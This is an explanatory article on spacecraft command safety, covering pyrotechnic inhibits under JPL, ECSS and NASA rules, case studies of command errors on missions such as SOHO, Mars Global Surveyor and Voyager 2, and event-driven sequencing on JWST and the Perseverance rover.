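Names vary between organisations. ECSS calls the two commands in flight "arm" and "fire", so its "arm" corresponds to JPL's "enable".

The timer is needed because a device that has fired can become a short circuit. JPL also requires a limit on the current, typically 5 to 7 amperes for the standard NASA initiator. Such a brief pulse could easily fall between two routine telemetry readings, so ECSS requires the spacecraft to store fast-changing values and report them afterwards. Operators can then tell a device that received no current from one that fired but failed to cut the bolt.

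On the launch pad, where people are nearby, several barriers guard against an accidental firing. After separation, only the enable and fire switches remain. If the fire switch has failed in the closed position, the device fires as soon as the enable command arrives. JPL therefore advises teams to consider this possibility when deciding at what point to enable a circuit. If both switches work but the circuit is already enabled, a single mistaken fire command will fire the device.

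One enable command often covers a group of devices. JPL allows this only if the order in which they fire does not matter to the mission. Suppose a lander has to open its parachute before it drops its heat shield, and one command enables both. If the heat shield's fire switch were stuck on, the heat shield would drop as soon as the team enabled the parachute. With separate enable commands, it would stay attached until the team enabled its release.

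Extra switches also make the device more likely to fail to fire when needed. If each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to close, a circuit with two of them fails about 2 times in 1,000. To compensate, JPL usually gives each device two initiators, each with its own circuit. If the circuits fail independently, both will fail about 4 times in a million. The second circuit adds another way for the device to fire by accident, so it needs its own enable and fire switches.

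### What software can block

The switches in the example are hardware, but flight software can decide whether to pass the enable and fire commands to them. NASA recommends that software check conditions such as the spacecraft's mode, the command's parameters and the order of events before it executes a hazardous command. If a condition is not met, the software should reject the command and alert the operators or the program that sent it. It should also display the status of every software inhibit.

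Onboard software checks do not cover every route to the hardware. ECSS requires some essential commands to work without onboard software, so that a team can recover a spacecraft whose computer has failed. Critical commands may also use this direct route, in which case the sender or the hardware has to provide the protection.

A software check also needs reliable information. Hayden and Tumer describe the loss of Mars Polar Lander, whose onboard software shut down the descent engine without any wrong command from Earth. A sensor on the landing gear had indicated touchdown while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground, because the movement of the legs as they deployed caused a false signal. The software relied on this one kind of sensor. Checking the altimeter, or whether the legs were still deploying, could have prevented the shutdown.

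### How many barriers the rules require

Most of the rules ask for at least two:

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPL 4.1.3.2 | Operator errors that could end the mission or seriously affect operations | Protection in the design, for example an enable command or a lockout in certain modes |
| JPL 4.3.4.3 | Pyrotechnic devices | An enable function for each event, separate from the fire function |
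| JPL 4.4.4.9 | Hazardous ground events and mission-critical flight events | At least two independent commands or actions |
| JPL 4.12.8.1 | High-voltage power supplies | At least two independent controls |
| ECSS 5.5.2b | Mission-critical functions | At least two separate command actions |

Under a note to 4.4.4.9, the requirement for a second command applies in flight only to activities with irreversible consequences. Requiring one for every camera movement would add work and give very little protection.

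NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* similarly prohibit any single software event or action from initiating an identified hazard. The software must also reject commands that arrive in the wrong order if that order could cause a hazard.

More barriers may be needed where people could be hurt. JPL notes that functions needed to protect human health typically have to tolerate two or more failures. A circuit needs at least three independent barriers to prevent an accidental firing after any two have failed.

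A device that needs two commands to fire may still have only one physical barrier. For example, the enable command might only change a value in the computer's memory, and the fire command might then close the circuit's only switch. This would stop a stray fire command, but if the switch failed closed, the device could fire without any command. JPL's pyrotechnic rule avoids this by requiring the enable and fire functions to be in series in the circuit. JPL also requires the state of hardware inhibits to be readable even when the spacecraft is switched off, so technicians can confirm that a circuit is safe before they work near it.

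### Designing commands to be less dangerous

Engineers can also reduce the harm a mistaken command can do, or leave a dangerous command out. A toggle command, for example, switches a device on if it is off and off if it is on, so an operator who is wrong about its current state will get the opposite of the intended result. JPL's section on commanding, 4.4.4, allows toggle commands only if there are also commands for each specific state and telemetry that shows the state, while ECSS prohibits them.

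JPL applies the same reasoning to commands that control two or more independent functions. Such a command must offer a "no change" option for each function, so that an operator adjusting one does not have to restate the setting of another and risk getting it wrong.

Section 4.4.4 also requires protection against all incorrect commands, and against correct commands sent at the wrong time if they could endanger the spacecraft, change it irreversibly, use up too much of its fuel or other supplies, or prevent it from receiving further commands.

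Protecting the command link is especially important because every later correction depends on it. Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) advise against designs that let operators switch off the command receiver. If the spacecraft can enter a state where it temporarily cannot receive commands, it should be able to leave that state by itself. ECSS forbids any command that would permanently stop the spacecraft from accepting commands.

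JPL requires flight software to be protected against unintended changes. Typically, the computer blocks writing to the software's memory until an operator deliberately enables it. JPL also wants commands to refer to named functions and parameters rather than memory addresses. It adopted this principle after a commanding error ended the Mars Global Surveyor mission. ECSS calls for a separate execute command after operators load mission-critical values into a hardware register (a small memory that controls a device), so that operators can read the values back and correct them before they take effect.

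### Restrictions on the ground

Ground software can keep a list of restricted commands and block them from being included in a load or transmitted until someone lifts the restriction. Disabling these commands by default is safer than relying on a warning, because an operator cannot send one by accident without first enabling it. For propulsion equipment, Goddard Space Flight Center recommends a set of restrictive commands, an electrical disconnect plug, or both. The plug is more certain protection while technicians can still reach the spacecraft, but only the commands can provide protection after launch.

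A mission can also require one person to prepare a hazardous command and another to release it, which gives the second person a reason to ask why it is needed now. The spacecraft can do part of this check itself by authenticating and authorising each command, which ECSS lists among possible security measures. Authentication confirms who sent the command, and authorisation confirms that the sender has the right to use that function. These measures can stop an intruder, but not an authorised operator who makes a mistake.

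In two-person confirmation, a second operator must confirm a hazardous command before it is sent. NASA's software requirements specify a weaker check for overriding a software function: two independent actions by one operator, such as pressing two separate buttons, or confirming the override and then entering a verification code. Requiring two actions protects against a slip of the hand, but an operator who has misunderstood the situation will complete both. A second person may notice the misunderstanding, unless both are working from the same incorrect procedure.

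JPL's Principle 9.1.8, which covers protection against errors after launch, does not prescribe any of these arrangements. It requires teams to:

- follow established procedures
- use only ground hardware and software that they have validated and keep under configuration control
- train new staff and keep current staff proficient
- validate and update their models of the spacecraft

A project can therefore write two-person confirmation into its procedures, but 9.1.8 does not oblige it to.

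Ground restrictions cannot stop an error that arises after transmission. On the radio link, JPL allows fewer than one in a billion frames, the blocks of data that carry commands, to contain an error that the receiver fails to detect. A wrong command is much more likely to come from a person or a program than from radio noise.

### Why two barriers help, and when they don't

As an invented example, suppose a team sends 1,000 command loads over a mission, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a mistaken fire command. If that command alone can fire the device, the chance of at least one accidental firing is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

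Now suppose the device also needs an enable command, which has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing by mistake. If the two mistakes are independent, the chance that both occur in the same load is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Over 1,000 loads, the risk of an accident falls to about 0.1 per cent.

This result assumes that the circuit returns to its disabled state after every load. If a mistaken enable command stays in effect unnoticed, a mistaken fire command in any later load will set off the device. The risk over the mission is then about 26 per cent, which is why the disable step at the end of the release matters.

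The calculation also changes if the mistakes are not independent. Suppose engineers put the enable and fire commands into one script for convenience, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone includes the script in a load by mistake. Both commands then go out together, and the risk is 63 per cent again, as if there were no enable command. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event defeats several barriers.

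Even if only a tenth of the mistaken enable commands come from a script that also fires the device, the chance of an accident per load is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than with independent mistakes. The risk over the mission is then about 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Risk over 1,000 loads |
| --- | --- |
| Fire command alone | 63% |
| Independent enable and fire commands, disabled after each load | 0.1% |
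| Independent enable and fire commands, never disabled | 26% |
| One mistaken enable command in ten comes from a script that also fires | 10% |
| One script always sends both | 63% |

A real release often has to use such a script. A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot wait for commands from Earth, so a stored sequence issues both the enable and fire commands. Requiring two commands still protects against a stray fire command from elsewhere or a fire switch that fails before the circuit is enabled, but not against starting the whole sequence at the wrong time.

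The European rules do not fully prevent this error. ECSS treats a command that starts an onboard schedule as a single function, however many commands the schedule contains. A schedule with separate arm and fire commands could therefore satisfy the rule about two command actions, even though a single command starts it. However, ECSS also requires that no command executed at the wrong time may lead to the loss of the mission. To meet this requirement, the schedule needs a barrier that the start command does not remove.

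This barrier could be a switch that closes only when two parts of the spacecraft separate, or an enable command that the team sends in a different session after checking the spacecraft's state. NASA accepts software, hardware, physical barriers and administrative controls as possible independent protection, but the team still has to check that they are independent. Goddard Space Flight Center warns that the main and backup lines of duplicated equipment can touch each other in a damaged cable. The same fault could defeat two inhibits whose wires run side by side.

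### Barriers against automated commands

An inhibit such as an open switch blocks the current whether a person, a stored sequence or an onboard planner sent the fire command. It therefore limits automated software as effectively as it limits people, provided that the software cannot remove it. NASA's definition of a hazardous command also covers commands that one part of the software sends to another, so the checks should apply to those too.

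A planner that is allowed to send both the enable and the fire command creates the same problem as the script. If it incorrectly determines that the spacecraft has separated from its carrier, it may send both commands, because both would be correct after separation. A constraint inside the planner may not prevent this, because the planner would check it against the same wrong information.

The simplest precaution is to leave the enable command out of the planner's available actions and have people send it. ECSS requires every command packet to identify its source, such as the ground or a particular onboard program, so flight software could enforce this by rejecting any enable command from the planner. Commands released from a schedule that the ground has loaded count as coming from the ground, so the team would also have to prevent the planner from adding to or editing that schedule.

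ECSS already separates authority in this way for changes of operating mode. The spacecraft must block transitions that its designers have forbidden, but people on the ground must be able to force them in exceptional cases, such as shutting down the spacecraft at the end of its life. Once they force a forbidden transition, the requirements for the spacecraft's safety no longer apply.

If only people can send the enable command, the spacecraft has to wait for them. This is acceptable for an antenna that can stay folded for another day, but not for a parachute. If the software must be able to fire the device without help from Earth, the remaining protection has to come from something the software cannot command, such as a switch that closes only on separation.

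## What happens when a wrong command passes the checks?

Inhibits and two-step commands protect only the functions that engineers have recognised as dangerous. Several of the worst command errors on robotic missions involved commands that looked routine, such as an antenna pointing update or an option to reduce wear on a gyroscope.

### How often command errors happen

JPL's definition of a command file error covers a mistake in a file sent to the spacecraft, a mistake in preparing or delivering the file, and a file that the team should have sent but didn't. Meshkat and Bryant explain in *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (2013) that an error counts regardless of its effect on the spacecraft, so the total includes many that did no harm.

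In *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, JPL staff reviewed 1,580 anomaly reports written between 1977 and 1991 for Voyager and the Venus orbiter Magellan, and classified 38 per cent as human error. This figure is a share of reported problems, not of commands sent, and not all human errors are command errors.

Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* compares the number of errors in each month of a mission with the team's workload. Errors correlated most strongly with the number of files sent (0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) and how new the work was (0.53), and less with the number of individual commands (0.31). The number of files and the novelty of the work together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in errors.

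Managers can use the Sigma Tool, a spreadsheet from the same project, to judge whether their error count is unusual. It treats each file as a trial with a fixed chance of error, and raises that chance by half in months of novel work. A team that sends 40 files in a month, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, should expect 0.4 errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. One error would be unremarkable, but three would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. In a month of novel work, the team should expect 0.6 errors.

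For one real project, the tool predicted an error about every two months during novel operations. Meshkat warned that the project's later error-free run might not mean the team had improved, because the team was sending few commands and repeating them often.

In a more detailed model of another project, the probability of a command error was 1.65 per cent on average, 1.84 per cent in early phases and critical events, and 0.78 per cent while cruising. If these are probabilities per file, 100 files would contain about two errors in a critical phase and fewer than one in cruise. These are modelled estimates, not counts, and Meshkat gives no figures for how many errors teams caught before transmission or how many did harm.

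### Phobos 1

The Soviet Union launched Phobos 1 toward Mars in July 1988. On 29 August, controllers sent it a software upload with a single-character error. According to The Space Review, the error switched off the attitude control system, which engineers would normally do only during ground testing. The spacecraft could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries ran down. Controllers first noticed a problem when Phobos 1 missed a communication session on 2 September, according to a page at UFRGS, a Brazilian university.

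A syntax check on the ground would have caught the typing error only if it had made the command invalid. The command was probably still valid, since the spacecraft acted on it. The Space Review also blames a lack of safeguards in the flight operating system. If the onboard software had rejected test commands during flight, the error would not have mattered. Grinnell College's *The Failed Phobos Missions to Mars* likewise argues that a design flaw probably caused what people called human error.

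### SOHO

Controllers lost contact with SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), on 25 June 1998, just after it had finished its two-year main mission. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself.

SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Gyro A controlled the roll in safe mode, gyro B detected excessive rolling, and gyro C served the attitude computer when it was using thrusters. To make the gyros last longer, the operations team changed several command procedures in early 1997. One change gave the procedure A_CONFIG_N an option to stop gyro A. This was safe only if the procedure also enabled the software that restarts the gyro in safe mode. The person who made the change did not know this and left out the command to enable it.

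The team used the option for the first time on 24 June 1998. An error in another procedure left gyro B on a setting that made the roll appear 20 times faster than it was. This triggered safe mode at 19:16 US Eastern time while gyro A was stopped.

The engineers corrected gyro B's setting but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. During the recovery, the attitude computer applied a drift correction to gyro A and so calculated a roll that did not exist. It fired thrusters to cancel this roll, which set the spacecraft spinning, and SOHO returned to safe mode at 22:35.

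Gyro A now showed no roll, while gyro B correctly showed that the spacecraft was rolling. The team decided that gyro B had failed and switched it off, which also removed the protection against excessive rolling. The next recovery attempt made the spin worse, and the signal disappeared just before 00:44. At any time in those five and a half hours, the team could have prevented the loss by checking whether gyro A was spinning.

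Several checks should have caught the errors:

- **Review of the change.** Nobody outside the operations team knew about the new option in A_CONFIG_N. Anyone looking over the day's script saw only the names of procedures, and this one had kept its name.
- **Simulation.** A NASA simulator tested each change separately but never all of them together, according to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013). Later simulations did show problems with the planned timeline, but engineers were still investigating them when the team began to carry it out.
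- **Recovery instructions.** These told operators to confirm that gyro A was spinning and to examine the last data stored before safe mode. They did neither. The control centre could not display those data conveniently, a defect that someone had reported in 1994.
- **Formal approval.** The team should have convened a review board before declaring a gyro failed, but it did not.

The team was in a hurry and had combined work it normally spread over separate 12-hour shifts into one continuous sequence, with no time set aside for problems. SOHO's designers had intended safe mode to give engineers at least 48 hours to think, but the team started its first recovery about two hours after SOHO entered safe mode, and its second after 46 minutes. In March, a similar shortcut had sent SOHO back into safe mode without lasting damage, which gave the team false confidence.

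Engineers later recovered the spacecraft. By December all its instruments were working, but it no longer had a backup roll gyro, according to NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998).

### NEAR's contingency script

In December 1998, missing commands made an aborted engine burn much more serious for NEAR, a spacecraft on its way to the asteroid Eros. The main engine shut down almost immediately after ignition because a safety limit on sideways acceleration was too low for a normal start. A prepared script then took over, but it lacked the commands to return attitude control from the large thrusters to the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel. NEAR lost contact with Earth for 27 hours, used 29 kilograms of fuel and reached Eros 13 months late.

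The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) attributes the omission to insufficient review and testing. The team had switched to SEQGEN since the engine's only previous firing and had to transfer some old scripts by hand. Guidance engineers and operators reviewed the new commands in detail on 7 December, but the spacecraft's system engineer did not take part. The script error does not explain the whole anomaly, because even after 128 simulations the board could not reproduce what happened after about the first 47 minutes.

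### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had been operating for ten years when an attempt to remove an inconsistency in its memory led to its loss. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the error to September 2005, when operators updated an antenna setting on the spacecraft's two redundant control systems at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference was harmless, but when it showed up in a later memory readout, the team decided to make the copies match.

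In June 2006, the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. The correction overwrote the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and the direction in which the spacecraft would point its main antenna in an emergency, but this caused no problems for five months.

On 2 November, a routine command to move the solar arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated the array as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an orientation that exposed a battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the power software classified the overheating as overcharging and stopped charging the battery. The other battery could not supply enough power on its own. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers could neither see nor correct the problem. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

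The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were inadequate to catch the errors. A range check would not have helped if both the number and the addresses were valid. Another memory readout after the June correction could have revealed the damage, just as the earlier one had revealed the harmless difference. NASA had reduced the mission's staff and budget over the years. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but it judged that such cuts can increase risk.

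### Voyager 2

On 21 July 2023, a command to adjust Voyager 2's antenna pointed it 2 degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the centre of its radio beam missed Earth by about 700 million kilometres.

Project manager Suzanne Dodd explains in Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?* (2023) that Voyager 2's flight controllers noticed the wrong parameters in a command and rebuilt it, but then accidentally sent the earlier version. No final check compared the approved file with the one going to the transmitter.

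JPL had dealt with a related weakness about two decades earlier, after command errors on Mars Global Surveyor and three other missions. The resulting review recommended giving every command a unique and clear identifier, one of its two most important recommendations according to NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson)* (2005). An identifier helps only if a person or software compares it with the approved one before transmission.

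As a safeguard, Voyager 2 automatically resets its orientation several times a year. The next reset, on 15 October, should have restored contact, but the team did not want to rely on it. They used a large antenna in Canberra to send an unusually strong signal commanding the spacecraft to turn back toward Earth, then waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. NASA's *Mission Update* (2023) reports that data began arriving again on 4 August.

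### Why the checks failed

The failures had four main causes, and some of the missions had more than one:

| Cause | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No suitable check existed | Phobos 1's software did not reject a ground-test function in flight |
| People skipped a check under time pressure | SOHO's team did not confirm that gyro A was spinning |
| A correct command ran in the wrong state | Mars Global Surveyor moved its solar arrays after losing their position limits |
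| A wrong parameter looked valid | Mars Global Surveyor's team specified the wrong memory addresses |

Extra reviewers would help more in some of these cases than in others. A reviewer with no schedule to keep might have insisted on checking SOHO's gyros. But a reviewer who read Mars Global Surveyor's November command would have found nothing wrong with it, because the same command would have been harmless in May. The reviewer would have needed to know what was in the spacecraft's memory to see the danger.

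Wrong parameters are hard to spot if nobody has an independent value to compare them with. Hayden and Tumer give the example of Mars Climate Orbiter, whose navigators received thruster data in English rather than metric units. This made the thrusters' effect on the trajectory appear 4.45 times too small. The Aerospace Corporation finds that simple errors, such as mixed-up units or typos, cause most satellite failures. It also finds that routine reviews often miss these errors because engineers can check equipment only against requirements they know about.

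Voyager 2 is hard to place in the table because the check caught the wrong parameter, but the team then sent the wrong file.

On three of the missions, the error affected something the spacecraft needed only in an emergency. SOHO's procedure, A_CONFIG_N, disabled part of safe mode, and its faulty option existed for 16 months before anyone used it. NEAR's script ran only after an aborted burn, and Mars Global Surveyor's antenna setting applied only in its contingency mode. These mistakes could not show up in normal flight, so to find them the teams would have had to simulate emergencies as well as planned operations.

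### Is review a guarantee, and does it catch most errors?

These cases show that human review does not always stop a wrong command. Mars Global Surveyor's team followed its procedures and still lost the spacecraft. NEAR's engineers held a detailed command review, and Voyager 2's team sent a command it had already rejected. SOHO is weaker evidence because nobody outside the operations team reviewed the crucial change, so it mainly shows what can happen without independent review.

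It is harder to show that review is the reason most errors were caught. SOHO offers a small comparison. In the same period, the team discussed changes to two other gyro procedures with the spacecraft's manufacturer, whose engineer pointed out that the restart software had to be enabled whenever gyro A stopped. The team used both procedures twice in 1997 without this problem, whereas the new part of A_CONFIG_N failed on its first use. But one of the discussed procedures had contained the necessary command before the change, so it might have worked without the engineer's advice.

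NASA also reports that command errors became less frequent on later JPL missions after the laboratory adopted nine recommendations from its review. The recommendations may have helped, but JPL ordered the review after a run of errors, so some improvement was likely anyway. The later missions may also have sent fewer files or done less novel work. According to NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015), JPL's analysts knew the error rates but had not quantified how much different remedies reduced them.

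Meshkat's model gives a 23.57 per cent probability of a mistake but only a 1.65 per cent probability of a command error. These figures appear to support the idea that teams stop most mistakes, but the probability of a command error is about 7 per cent of the probability of a mistake in every phase of the mission, which suggests that the ratio was assumed in the model rather than measured. Meshkat does not explain what stops the other mistakes from becoming command errors.

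LADEE's constraint checker found errors in perhaps every other command cycle, which is more direct evidence that checks before transmission catch errors. But the checker was software, so its success does not show how many errors human reviewers would have found.

Review plausibly catches most errors, but nobody has demonstrated it. Teams rarely publish the errors they catch early, while a lost spacecraft leads to a public investigation. No mission has flown without review for comparison, and a low error rate could also come from writing commands carefully or reusing tested sequences.

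A mission could estimate how many errors its reviews miss by having two engineers check the same command loads separately. Suppose one finds ten errors and the other finds eight, with six on both lists. The second engineer found six of the first engineer's ten, which suggests that the second engineer catches about 60 per cent of errors. If so, the second engineer's eight errors came from a total of about 13. Together they found 12, so about one error probably got past both. The true number would be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as the wrong addresses on Mars Global Surveyor may have been.

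## How much can a sequence decide for itself by reacting to events?

The command that triggered the loss of Mars Global Surveyor would have been harmless a few months earlier, when the spacecraft was in a different state. A sequence can avoid some errors of this kind by checking the spacecraft's state before it acts. An event-driven sequence can also adapt to a cold morning or a missing target by following branches written beforehand, without any planning on board.

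### One sequence in three versions

In this version of the invented camera mast example, the flight rule now forbids moving the motor when it is colder than −40 °C. The heater needs between 8 and 20 minutes to warm the motor, depending on the weather. Each turn of the mast takes about two minutes, and the camera observes each of two rocks for ten minutes.

| Fixed times | Wait until warm | Skip a missing target |
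| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:00 Turn on the heater | 09:00 Turn on the heater | 09:00 Turn on the heater |
| 09:20 Turn the mast to rock A | When the motor reaches −40 °C, turn to rock A. If it is still colder after 20 minutes, go to the last step | The same |
| 09:25 Observe rock A | When the mast stops, observe rock A | When the mast stops, look for rock A. Observe it if found, otherwise go on |
| 09:35 Turn the mast to rock B | Then turn to rock B | Then turn to rock B |
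| 09:40 Observe rock B | When the mast stops, observe rock B | When the mast stops, look for rock B. Observe it if found, otherwise go on |
| 09:50 Turn off the heater | Turn off the heater | Turn off the heater |

On a mild morning, the motor is warm by 09:08. The fixed version still waits until 09:20 and finishes at 09:50, while the second version finishes at 09:32. If the heater is broken, the fixed version turns a cold motor and breaks the flight rule, whereas the second version stops without moving the mast. However, the second version relies on the temperature sensor. If the sensor is stuck at −30 °C, the second version will start the motor at once, however cold the motor is.

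If the rover has stopped slightly short of its planned position and rock A is out of view, the first two versions spend ten minutes observing bare ground. The third takes a minute to look for the rock, moves on and finishes at 09:24. When both rocks are in view, the third version finishes two minutes later than the second because of its two searches.

Without the 20-minute limit, a broken heater would leave the sequence waiting forever. The waits for the mast to stop also need limits, in case it jams. If the turns take two minutes as expected, the third version ends by 09:46. Nobody knows in advance exactly when the camera will operate, but the team can safely schedule a relay pass for 10:00.

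### Virtual Machine Language

*Survey of Command Execution Systems for NASA Spacecraft and Robots* (Verma, Jónsson and colleagues, 2005) reported that most spacecraft still ran simple sequences, typically without conditions or loops. A single failure might make the spacecraft abandon a whole plan even when parts of it were still safe to run.

Virtual Machine Language (VML) was already changing this on some missions. According to NASA's *Virtual Machine Language Controls Remote Devices*, Chris Grasso created it at Lockheed Martin for the Spitzer Space Telescope. Fifteen NASA deep-space missions had used it by 2014, according to Grasso and Lock's *Flight-Ground Integration* (2014). They include several JPL missions, such as Mars Odyssey and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter.

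Operators write scripts in Virtual Machine Language (VML) on the ground, and a program on the spacecraft interprets them. The scripts can branch, repeat steps, read telemetry and calculate command arguments. Operators can also write reusable blocks that any sequence can call with different values. Mobility Engineering's *Virtual Machine Language* reports that such blocks let a spacecraft respond to anomalies or carry out aerobraking (slowing by dipping into a planet's atmosphere) without new flight software.

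VML is more restrictive than a general programming language. Each sequence engine runs only one instruction at a time, although a spacecraft can run several engines in parallel. VML's designers also wanted to prevent most of the mistakes that operators could make in a language such as C. Operators can still put a valid command in the wrong branch, so teams have to test their sequences. A ground tool runs them on the VML flight code at several thousand times real time, so a day's sequence takes less than a minute.

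Later versions can express more complicated behaviour. Riedel and Grasso's *Virtual Machine Language 2.1* describes state machines that users define by naming the states and the conditions for moving between them. Several machines can share a transition, which they make together once the conditions in all of them are true. This is useful when instruments depend on one another, but a reviewer can no longer understand one machine without reading the others.

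Kennedy Space Center used VML to run a mock-up of a lunar instrument package on a Hawaiian volcano in July 2012. Some of the scientists were reluctant to use it at first because they wanted to control every step of their instruments. When VML was briefly unavailable, they had to enter all the values and commands by hand, and soon wanted it back.

### PLEXIL

In NASA's Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL), a step waits until its start condition is true, then runs only if its precondition is also true. If the precondition is false or unknown, the step fails. A missing temperature reading would therefore keep the camera mast from turning.

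PLEXIL allows loops, parallel steps and responses to failures. Brat explains in *Software Verification for Space Applications* that PLEXIL's designers wanted every plan to have one unambiguous meaning and to be free of deadlocks, in which two steps wait for each other forever. They also kept the syntax simple so that other software could check the plans, for example by model checking.

A PLEXIL plan always gives the same result for the same series of events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Engineers can therefore replay a failure exactly if they know the sensor readings. They still can't know beforehand which events will occur or in what order.

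### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb is out of contact with the ground for roughly two-thirds of each day. About once a week, its operators send enough observations for about ten days, divided into "visits". Each visit has its own pointing and its own guide star, which the telescope tracks to hold itself steady.

*The JWST Observation Plan Executive* (Zak and Crawford, 2025) describes the onboard program that works through the list of visits. Every visit has an earliest start time, a latest start time and an end time. The program waits if it reaches a visit too early and skips the visit if it is too late. Otherwise it checks that the spacecraft and the necessary instruments are available, then calls a JavaScript script for each activity. The scripts send a command only after the previous one has succeeded.

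If a script reports an error, the program has six possible responses:

- continue
- skip the rest of one sequence of activities
- skip a group of sequences (not in use in 2025)
- skip the rest of the visit
- stop the whole plan
- for a fatal error, trigger the fault protection, which ends all scripts and puts the instruments in a safe state

The program can also mark a faulty instrument as unavailable and skip any observation that needs it. People on the ground are supposed to investigate the fault before making the instrument available again.

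The program can skip a visit but cannot change the order of the visits. *Event-Driven Operations on JWST* (Barker, Zak and Balzano) listed only four reasons for a skip: a missed time window, a guide star the telescope could not find, a target it could not find, or an offline instrument. By 2025, the list also included a full data recorder, hardware problems and errors in the visit file.

### What Webb gains when an observation fails

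The Hubble Space Telescope runs each command at a fixed time. Zonak explains in *Event-Driven Operations, OSS and JWST* that if Hubble fails to find a guide star, it has to skip the observation and sit idle until the next one is due. After the same failure, Webb can start its next visit at once if that visit's time window is already open.

If Webb fails to identify a guide star, it can try another. *JWST Fine Guidance Sensor Commissioning and Performance During Operations* (Vila, Barringer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a visit can list up to three candidates. The telescope tries to identify each of the first two up to three times before moving to the next. It finds and tracks the correct star about 96 per cent of the time.

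In the year to June 2026, 3.2 per cent of Webb's observations failed and 1.1 per cent were skipped, according to *JWST Implementation of Approved Programs* from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates the telescope. The failure rate is similar to Hubble's, so Webb's advantage is losing less time with each failure. If failed observations are of average length, and each would otherwise have left the telescope idle for its whole slot, moving on to the next observation saves at most about 3 per cent of observing time, or 12 days a year. STScI's *JWST Proposal Implementation and Execution* reports that 9.3 per cent of observations failed in the first year, so the saving then could have been nearly three times as large.

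The true saving is smaller, because searching for guide stars takes time and the next visit's window may not be open. Henry and Kinzel (2012), in *High-level simulation of JWST event-driven operations*, note that time-critical visits can leave gaps. For example, if a planet will pass in front of its star at a known hour, Webb can't observe the event early. The data from the failed observation are also still missing, although STScI usually reschedules it.

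Webb saves time on successful observations too, because it doesn't have to wait out unused margin. Arvai, Jones and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons Learned from Operating NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* that Webb collects science data more than 80 per cent of the time. They credit the event-driven approach with much of this efficiency but do not measure its share.

### Letting software choose a path or a rock

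Perseverance's AutoNav software picks the rover's path itself instead of selecting a branch that people wrote beforehand. But people set the destination and end time of each drive, mark areas to avoid, and set limits on wheel slip, tilt and other measurements. While the rover moves, its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second.

An AutoNav drive normally ends when it reaches its time limit, because the team wants the rover to go as far as possible without delaying later activities. If AutoNav can't find a safe path, it stops, which Verma and colleagues also consider normal and helpful.

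By December 2025, AutoNav had driven 32 kilometres, or 75 per cent of Perseverance's total distance. For another 23 per cent, the rover followed a path sent from Earth. Maimone and colleagues say that over 90 per cent of the driving was autonomous, which must include more than AutoNav. An earlier figure of 88 per cent, from October 2022, included stretches where the rover mapped the ground but followed a path that people had set. On previous NASA rovers, autonomous navigation accounted for only 7 per cent of the distance.

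The share can be much higher on a single drive. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one sol, and AutoNav chose the path for 98 per cent of it.

When a limit stops a drive, people decide whether to change the limit. After the sandy ripple stopped Perseverance on sol 548, the drivers raised the slip limit from 60 to 90 per cent and tried again three sols later, but a separate limit on average slip stopped the rover. The drivers then adjusted all the slip settings, and the rover crossed the ripple on sol 555.

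In December 2024, the ground was so featureless that the rover could not reliably measure its movement from images. The drivers switched off the usual protection and wrote their own check, which required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose this distance because, according to its mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after spinning its wheels in place for that far. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to get stuck.

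JPL's AEGIS software makes a similar choice about rocks. It finds them in a camera image, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, such as size or brightness, and points an instrument at the best match. This lets a rover study a rock at the end of a drive before anyone on Earth has seen the place. Because scientists choose the instrument, the measurement and the kind of rock in advance, AEGIS can't decide to drill into a rock, though it may pick an uninteresting one.

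Reviewers of an AutoNav drive can simulate a likely path, but the rover may take another. They therefore have to judge whether every path within the boundaries and limits would be acceptable. Reviewers of AEGIS likewise need to be comfortable with the instrument pointing at any rock the software might select.

### How many paths does someone have to check?

A sequence with fixed times has one path. The second version of the mast sequence has two, because the motor either warms up in time or doesn't. The third has five. In one, the motor stays cold, and the other four are the combinations of finding or missing each of the two rocks.

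A sequence with ten independent two-way branches has 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) possible paths. A person spending five minutes on each path would take about 85 hours to read them all, and a simulator that takes 20 seconds per run would take less than six hours. With 20 branches there are more than a million paths, and the same simulator would take about eight months.

Teams can avoid most of this work by designing the branches carefully. If every branch returns the spacecraft to the same state, whether or not the observation succeeded, the next branch doesn't depend on what happened earlier. The team can then test the two sides of each branch separately. Ending the sequence at the first failure also reduces the number of paths to eleven, with ten that stop at a failure and one that runs to the end.

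| Arrangement of ten two-way branches | Cases to check |
| --- | --- |
| In a row, with effects that carry over | 1,024 |
| In a row, with a common end state after each | 20 |
| Each branch either continues or ends the sequence | 11 |

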